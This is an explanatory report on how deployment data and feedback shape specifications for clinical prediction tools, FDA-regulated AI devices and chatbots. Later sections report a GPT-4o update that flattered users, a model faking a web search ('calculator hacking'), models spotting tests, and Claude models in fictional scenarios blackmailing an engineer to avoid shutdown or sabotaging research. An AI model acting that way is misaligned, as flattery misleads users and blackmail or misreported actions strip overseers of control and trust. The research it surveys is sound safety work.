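*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the people it could have helped.

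A hypothetical example shows why this may go unnoticed. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and the hospital used to treat everyone.

| | Alive after six months, everyone treated | Alive after six months, only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
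| AUC of the model | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's AUC goes up because the difference between the two groups has grown. A hospital that judged the pilot by AUC would call it a success and might require the next version to reach 0.71.

A model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. If nobody used to get an effective treatment and doctors now give it to high-risk patients, those patients' outcomes will become more like everyone else's. The model will then seem less accurate, and the hospital might withdraw it even though it is helping.

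A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or they have changed treatment only for patients for whom the change makes no difference. A specification that requires a decision tool to stay calibrated in use, without allowing for its effect on treatment, therefore excludes any tool that improves outcomes.

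The proofs cover a simplified case where doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one fact with two possible values. Real tools are more complex, but the examples show that accuracy after deployment can't establish whether patients are better off. To find that out, van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

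Doctors who follow a model's prediction may also never find out that it has become outdated. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that estimates who would survive on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose doctors don't offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, and the model puts people who have had a stem-cell transplant in this group. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receives it.

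### Two versions of Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital, using a definition of sepsis based on clinical signs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC in that test was 0.63. The model caught a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that it flagged 18% of all hospital stays.

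A Michigan researcher said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Billing codes are a proxy, much like the health costs in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. Hospitals already had the codes, which show what the hospital charged for, not when a patient became ill.

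Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model's AUC was 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after clinicians seemed to have recognised the illness. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they suspect an infection. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suggested that some of the model's data had unintentionally encoded doctors' suspicions.

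Ordinary hospital records can mislead developers because they show what doctors did as well as how patients were. A model can score well by learning from the doctors' actions, but it will then be least useful before anyone suspects a problem, which is when it is most needed.

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It was designed to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a widely used clinical definition, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that version 2 addressed earlier concerns about the model's methods (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Criticism doesn't fully explain the update, since Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that work on it had begun in February 2021, a few months before Wong's first study came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022).

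The new version is clearly better. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, where version 2 sent the alerts and version 1 ran silently. Across the four systems, version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, while version 1 had 0.65 to 0.84. With each model set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. Version 2 also seems to rely less on doctors' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC for Sepsis-3 when they excluded predictions made after doctors had ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors also use when they suspect sepsis.

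Experience with version 1 apparently led to a better specification for version 2, but version 2's performance figures depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. They can evaluate each hospital stay once, usually by the highest risk score before sepsis began, or check whether sepsis followed within a few hours of each prediction.

| Study | Use of version 2 | AUC per stay | AUC per prediction |
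|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Live alerts, trained locally | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | Silent, trained locally | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts Medicine | Silent, not trained locally | 0.86 | 0.62 |

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) why scoring each stay once can overstate a model's performance. It ignores false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alarm. They found about six false alerts for every true one when they counted stays, and 24 when they counted predictions. They calculated accuracy hour by hour and averaged it, so their low figure may be due as much to this method as to the lack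 of local training.

If a hospital required its next sepsis tool to have an AUC of at least 0.85, the same software could pass or fail on the same patients, depending on which method the hospital chose. The result also depends on which patients are included. In Dutta and colleagues' study, patients went home from the emergency department after two-thirds of visits, and most of them were easy to recognise as low-risk. Among those admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

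Wong and colleagues excluded from their figures patients who developed sepsis during their first hour and had no blood count available, because Epic advises against relying on version 2 in those circumstances. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. A specification that copied the published measures would set no standard for them, although they were among the first to become seriously ill. A hospital could help them by speeding up its blood tests, but trying to improve the AUC would not lead it to do so.

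### Did version 1 affect the data for version 2?

At all four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, version 1 had been sending alerts before staff switched to version 2. Each health system trained version 2 on its own past records, which probably came from the years when version 1 was in use. If so, version 2 was trained partly on data from patients whom version 1 had already affected.

An alert could make a tool look either less or more accurate than it is. If an alert led to early treatment that prevented sepsis, it would look like a false alarm, as in Vaid and colleagues' simulation. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who would otherwise have had neither. Researchers using Sepsis-3 identify infections from these orders, so if the patient's organs are also failing for some other reason, the records will show a case of sepsis. Patients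 who had sepsis but never had these orders don't count as cases, which is the problem of selective labels again.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such orders may have inflated version 2's accuracy. They consider a large effect unlikely because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch, and staff had already been getting alerts from version 1. This is evidence against a sudden change, but it can't rule out an effect that already existed under version 1. The silent trial at Mass General Brigham is better evidence, since version 2 had an AUC of 0.89 without sending alerts that could have influenced doctors.

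Nobody has measured how much version 1 changed the training data for version 2. That would require a record of what staff did after each alert, or comparable hospitals that never used the model.

These studies also do not show whether version 2 saves lives. There is some evidence that version 1 helped patients despite its poor accuracy. Epic (2021) cited an independent randomised trial in one emergency department that linked its alerts to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. The hospital sent the alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors, which may have mattered more than the model. If so, a specification for the next model alone would leave out the more important factor, who receives the alerts.

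As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1, according to Epic, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2.

### The first device of its kind

A regulator can also make an early product into a model for later ones. In the United States, a company can ask for a De Novo classification for a low- or moderate-risk medical device that has no predicate, meaning no comparable device already legally on the market. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category and usually sets "special controls", which are conditions that every later device in the category must meet. Other companies can then use the first device as a predicate. The sepsis product described above, the ImmunoScore, took this route in 2024.

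An earlier example is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph a patient's eyes, and the software advises them to refer the patient to a specialist or repeat the screening in 12 months. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, it was the first authorised device to make a screening decision without a clinician having to interpret the images.

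The company behind IDx-DR tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It correctly identified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those who didn't. The FDA then wrote special controls for all "retinal diagnostic software devices". The FDA didn't state in the regulation where each control came from, but several closely match the product and its trial.

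| IDx-DR and its trial | Condition for later devices |
|---|---|
| Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures | The maker must provide training and test whether it improves users' performance |
| Staff used one model of camera | The maker must measure how results vary with the camera and the user |
| The trial compared the software's results with expert readings | The maker must report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with confidence intervals |
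| The trial took place in primary care | The label must describe the patients and the setting of the tests |

FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* requires a description of the patients and setting, which lets a buyer see whether a device has been tested on people like its own patients. The regulation, reproduced by Innolitics, begins by requiring software checks based on a "comprehensive hazard analysis". Makers must also plan for software component failures and operator mistakes, even if none occurred in a trial, so this first product led to requirements that go well beyond the problems seen in use.

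The maker of a later device must measure the same things as IDx-DR's maker did, but the regulation itself doesn't require the device to match IDx-DR's scores or reach a minimum sensitivity. Although the label must warn that follow-up care is essential, the maker doesn't have to find out how many patients referred to a specialist see one, or whether fewer people go blind.

Competitors soon followed. FDA (2022) cleared a product from AEYE Health under the same regulation, and FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database also lists clearances for Eyenuk. Both companies had to provide the kinds of evidence that the regulation describes, so the first company's trial still affects how its competitors test their products.

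### Chains of predicates

Few AI devices go through De Novo. Of the 903 on the FDA's list by August 2024, 877 were cleared by comparison with a predicate and 22 had a De Novo classification, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for people who work in medical regulation. To be "substantially equivalent" to its predicate, a device must have the same intended use. It can use different technology if this doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the maker shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

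A device cleared in this way can be the predicate for another, so a new product may be several steps away from the one regulators first examined. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced such chains for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023). More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate that didn't use AI. The AI's task often changed from one device in a chain to the next, especially in radiology.

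If the predicate has no AI, the regulators who reviewed it had no reason to ask about things that matter mainly for AI, such as whether the training data resemble the patients the software will serve. The FDA can still ask about them when it reviews the new device, and the maker must show that the new technology is as safe and effective as the old. But the comparison starts from a product that fails in different ways. An image viewer can display a scan badly, while AI software that marks possible tumours can miss one on a clear scan.

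Small losses can also add up. Suppose each new device in a chain is two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, and reviewers accept the difference each time because other measures are slightly better. If the first device catches 90% of cases, the sixth will catch 80%, though no reviewer approved a ten-point drop. The FDA has no fixed allowance like this, but it cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis software on its overall performance although the product had missed the company's own target.

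Muehlematter and colleagues found few recalls that might have involved the AI in these devices. This is somewhat reassuring, but most of the devices were new, and a hospital may not realise that an AI tool caused a missed diagnosis. Their study shows that the chains exist and that tasks change along them, but it does not show that patients have been harmed as a result.

### Changes approved in advance

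Comparing a new device with an earlier one (its predicate) is awkward for software that its makers update often. Companies used to need a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let them submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make the planned changes without applying again.

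Under the FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, a company should describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, it might propose to retrain a model every year on new patients and release the result only if sensitivity and specificity stay above certain levels. The special controls for retinal software already included a related requirement that makers have a protocol describing how large a technical change would have to be to affect safety or effectiveness.

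The advantage is that the company has to choose its tests before it sees the new data, so it can't respond to a disappointing result by deciding that some other measure matters more. The FDA can also reject a plan that relies on poor data. But the company chooses those tests when it knows least about how people will use the product. If it has overlooked a harm, it could release several new versions that each pass every test in the plan before anyone outside the company reviews the matter again.

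Van Amsterdam and colleagues object more specifically that the FDA's 2023 guiding principles for change control plans seem to focus monitoring mostly on predictive performance. Under a plan that allowed any update with a stable or rising AUC, the radiotherapy model would pass even though patients died sooner. A plan that called for retraining whenever performance fell could also do harm. The hospital alarm might seem to be getting worse only because nurses were preventing the deteriorations it predicted, and retraining would then make it stop flagging those patients. A plan could guard against this by requiring the company to track treatments and patients' outcomes, or to keep some recent data from places that don't use the device.

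The plans also affect what later companies have to match. When a company's predicate is a device with such a plan, the law requires the company to compare its own device with the version the FDA originally cleared, before any changes under the plan. Competitors therefore don't get a lower standard if updates have made the predicate worse, and they don't have to match any improvements.

### Cancers found between screenings

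A large Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows what it takes to measure a harm that is slow to show up in routine use. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,915 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists examine each mammogram. For women in the AI group, AI sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot possible cancers.

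Early results showed that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI and that screening found 29% more cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. A clinic running an ordinary pilot could have counted both readings and detected cancers within months. But more detected cancers don't necessarily mean fewer missed ones. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and finding more of these would raise the total without helping anyone.

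The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their main outcome. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

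The trial was designed to test whether AI was acceptably close to normal screening, not whether it was better. The researchers decided beforehand to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher, and the upper end of the confidence interval fell just inside this limit. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or relatively large (38 compared with 48), but the researchers reported these figures only descriptively.

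Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures need some care because they depend on both the number of cancers found at screening and the number missed. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found and 82 missed with AI, and 262 found and 93 missed without it. If AI had found the same 338 cancers but missed 93, its sensitivity would have been 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra cancers found, some of which may have been harmless. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers that hadn't spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, the type most likely to be harmless.

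The Swedish trial assigned women to AI at random, so the researchers had a comparison group whose care the AI had not affected. A hospital that introduces a tool everywhere at once loses that group. It may also have to wait a long time for the outcome it cares about. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. A specification based on the earlier results could have set thresholds for workload and detection, but it would have had no figure for the cancers that screening missed.

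## What do AI companies learn from use, and what do they miss?

The researchers in the Swedish trial waited years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A company that runs a chatbot can compare two versions of it within days, because millions of people use it and the company can store what they type. But its record of a user usually ends when the conversation does, so the company will probably never find out if somebody stops taking their medication after a chat.

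### From one version to the next

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in the year after its release in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts each update with a model that has learned from a large collection of text. It trains the model to imitate good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

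One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether people like it. Users can supply this last score by clicking the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In the simplest arrangement, the total reward for an answer is

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

where each *r* is the score from one signal and each *w* is the weight that the company gives it. These weights work as an unwritten part of the specification, because they settle which quality wins when two of them conflict.

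Use also affects the decision to release a new version. In an A/B test, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the product. OpenAI also collects prompts from old conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, tries them on each new model, and considers the results when deciding whether to launch it, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

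Finally, OpenAI revises its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. But violating the Model Spec blocks a launch only if someone has written a test for the violation and decided that a bad result should stop the release. In early 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. It also had tests for deception and made-up facts, but mainly used them to track progress.

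### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two accounts OpenAI published within about a week.

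The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of the model's memory of past chats, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user wants to leave a steady job to sell homemade candles. A company's main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while two new signals each score the candid answer at 0.4 and the flattering one at 0.9. If the company adds either new signal with a weight of 20%, the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.66. If it adds both, leaving 60% for the main signal, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.64. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

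Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. The model did well on OpenAI's tests of its behaviour, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time chatting with each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' reactions. It went with the users' reactions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

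In this case, the company gave a figure more weight than an impression, as probably also happened at the hospital's requirements meeting. This is only one case, but the company explained how it made the decision.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Unlike the hospital with its laboratory feed, OpenAI had a suitable requirement but no test for it.

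A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. People who enjoy being agreed with will click thumbs up, so testing ten times as many of them would only have given OpenAI a more precise measure of how much they liked the update. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That may be an improvement, but long-term satisfaction can miss the same problem, because people can stay satisfied for years with a friend who never disagrees with them.

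Wide release exposed the problem quickly. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and realised by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company also thanked the people who had spoken up, so written complaints may have alerted it to a problem that the ratings hid. Supporters of iterative deployment could fairly count this as a success, although restoring the old version couldn't undo anything people had done on the new one's advice.

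A critic writing in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin". The second account was more detailed and listed several changes to the launch process:

- OpenAI would test new models for sycophancy.
- It could block a launch over deception, unreliability or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing by experts.
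- In some cases, volunteers would try a model and comment on it before its release.

OpenAI's sycophancy tests address a failure that had already happened. Its commitment to act on qualitative evidence could also prevent failures that nobody has a test for, so it is the more valuable change if OpenAI keeps to it. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether OpenAI does, because the commitment sets no threshold for acting.

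A company can also look for sycophancy without asking users whether they liked an answer. In 2026, Anthropic used software to judge whether its chatbot, Claude, was willing to push back, held its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people wanted personal guidance. The figure was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. This model would have passed a launch test that only limited the overall rate to 10%, despite the higher rates on those two subjects.

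### Counting people in crisis

In its second account of the April episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Soon afterwards, Rolling Stone reported on people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* comments, "I would love to know how often this actually happens."

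OpenAI published estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so even a tiny percentage represents many people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
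| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people showed more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. Distress is common in any large population, and the figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of it.

A small pilot could easily have missed such cases. Among 1,000 users, an average of 0.7 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and there is about a 50% chance that none would. A random sample of a million users would include about 700, typically varying by about 26, or 4%, by chance. That would provide enough conversations to sort into types, show to doctors and turn into tests.

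With so many users, mistakes in classifying conversations become a bigger problem than chance. If *p* is the true share of users with a sign, *s* is the share of these whom the software detects, and *f* is the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake, the measured share is

$$s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose 0.07% of users have the mental health problem being measured, and the software detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. It will then flag 0.16% of all users, more than twice the true share, and most of those flagged will be false alarms. Halving the false-alarm rate would reduce the estimate to 0.11% without any change in users' mental health. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly affect its figures. Anyone who used them as a threshold for a later model would have to keep the method the same.

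OpenAI already tested its models on suicide and self-harm. Field data led the company to add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future releases. It also led the company to make several goals more explicit in the Model Spec, including that models should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the models' answers.

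According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August scored 27% on the new mental health test and 51% on the emotional reliance test. The 3 October update scored 93% and 98%, respectively.

These scores probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a random 10% of prompts. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%.

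OpenAI also estimated smaller, though still large, improvements in actual use than on its tests. Failures on the mental health test fell by 90%, but in difficult conversations with real users they fell by an estimated 65%. For emotional reliance, failures fell by 95% on the test and about 80% in use. Clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

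All of these figures measure how closely answers followed OpenAI's guidelines, which is a proxy for whether they helped anyone. To learn whether the answers helped, the company would have to find out how people were doing weeks or months later.

The new tests also came late. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reviewed the problem after a New York Times article about a chatbot whose answers had sent people "spiraling". The August version of GPT-5 still launched without either test, and OpenAI could run them on it only afterwards. At launch, the company said it was working on better tests in this area.

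The relevant conversations were presumably in OpenAI's logs long before October, but the company couldn't count them until it had defined what it was looking for. It begins this work by mapping the kinds of harm that might occur. Someone could have done that before ChatGPT had any users, by asking what it should do if a person seems to be losing touch with reality. From use, OpenAI then learned how common the problem was and got realistic examples.

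### Replaying real conversations

Tests based on old failures can't show how a new model will behave in the ordinary conversations that make up most of its use. In December 2025, OpenAI described "production evaluations", which build tests from such conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reported on a fuller version in June 2026, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

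The researchers randomly chose conversations with the current model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next answer. Software searched the answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counted the familiar kinds, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the new model's release, the researchers repeated the counts on real conversations to see how accurate their predictions had been.

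Models seldom identify replayed conversations as tests, because the prompts come from real users. This is useful, since a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify tests, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

The method's main finding is "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had done a search. Nobody had designed a test for this. Williams and colleagues found that replaying old conversations would have exposed it before release, although they did the analysis afterwards. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so the evidence that the method can find new problems comes from one fairly common example.

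They also compared replayed conversations with OpenAI's collection of prompts that had caused trouble before. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while the older prompts did so in 7, about the same as chance. The numbers are small, but this is direct evidence that a collection of past failures can be a poor guide to whether the next model will be better or worse.

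The replays were less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed. They also predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 messages, but the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce.

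For these tests, OpenAI left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow it to learn from their data. It also left out temporary chats, which people with an embarrassing or frightening problem may be especially likely to use. The tests don't cover uses that begin only after a release, and OpenAI says they can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages.

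The tests also examine only one answer at a time, so they could miss a chatbot gradually strengthening somebody's delusion over a hundred messages, none of which looks alarming alone. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the predictions, but those experiments concerned how often misbehaviour occurs, not its effect on users. OpenAI's mental health work did include a separate set of long, difficult conversations.

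Each replayed conversation also partly reflects the previous model, since the user was replying to its answers. This feedback loop seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Williams and colleagues estimated that their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the test system had been perfectly realistic.

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Some of this gap may be due to the age of the WildChat data, which would mean that even good field data become less useful as people find new uses for a product.

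### Does fixing one failure prevent others?

When a company finds that a model has failed in use, it often writes a test for that failure and trains the next model until it passes. Over several versions, the specification can become largely a list of things that once went wrong. Whether this makes the model safer depends on how far each fix carries over to situations not on the list.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines a failure that researchers found in fictional scenarios, not in customers' conversations. In these scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. That training had been enough when people mainly used Claude to chat, but in the scenarios the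 model had tools and could act by itself.

The researchers tried to close the gap by training Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of text. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three sets of scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training text | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
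| The same, with more reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test eventually reduced misbehaviour on the test, but not in separate audits that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. The company loses a useful test and may believe it has solved the problem.

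The advice conversations worked better. In these, a person, not the AI, is tempted to break a rule or evade oversight for a reasonable goal, and the AI helps them think it through. The model trained on them did as well on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it did best in the wider audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

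Training on general principles helped too. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

Something similar seems to have happened with released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. The experiments come from one company and mostly involved its smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

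Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This is only a brief remark in a statement of research plans, but it suggests that teaching principles had not solved the problem.

The fixes that OpenAI reported in July 2026 carried over from its incident-based tests to actual use, but this is compatible with Anthropic's findings. OpenAI wanted its tests to match the variety and length of real tasks, so the model needed to generalise only to fairly similar tasks, whereas Kutasov and colleagues looked for improvement in situations quite unlike the training. A fix may therefore work well only while people keep using the model for similar tasks.

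Fixing known failures is also becoming easier. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, and for each kind it found a fix that improved the relevant scores without making the models less capable. But it worked on each kind separately, and the changes in OpenAI's April update had also looked good individually. OpenAI's October update to GPT-5 did much better on the new mental health tests, but its rate of made-up answers on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. The increase may be unrelated to the mental health training, and OpenAI noticed it only because it was still running the older factual test.

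If AI can easily fix whatever a company measures, the choice of what to measure will matter more. A company that turns a failure into a test can teach the model through different material instead of training it on similar examples, as Kutasov and colleagues did with advice. A good score is then some evidence that the lesson has carried over, which it couldn't be if the model had been trained on thousands of cases just like the test.

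## What can a clean field record show about rare failures?

OpenAI can measure misbehaviour that occurs in about one ChatGPT message in 200,000 because it has many messages to examine. Most pilots are far smaller, and many record no serious failures. How reassuring that is depends mainly on the pilot's exposure, meaning the amount of use in which a failure could have appeared, and on whether anyone would have noticed one.

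### The chance of seeing a failure

The earlier calculation for an assistant that errs once in 100,000 uses was a case of a general formula. If each use fails with probability *p* and the uses are independent, all *n* of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In the invented hospital, suppose a fault in the laboratory data feed matters for one patient in 10,000. Among the pilot's 2,000 patients, the chance that this happens at least once is

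$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{2{,}000}\approx 18\%$$

If staff notice only a share *d* of failures, *p* becomes *pd*. When they notice half, the chance that the hospital learns of the fault falls to about 10%. For a 95% chance of learning of it, the hospital would need roughly 60,000 patients, or 30,000 if staff noticed every failure. Improving monitoring may cost less than running a pilot thirty times the size.

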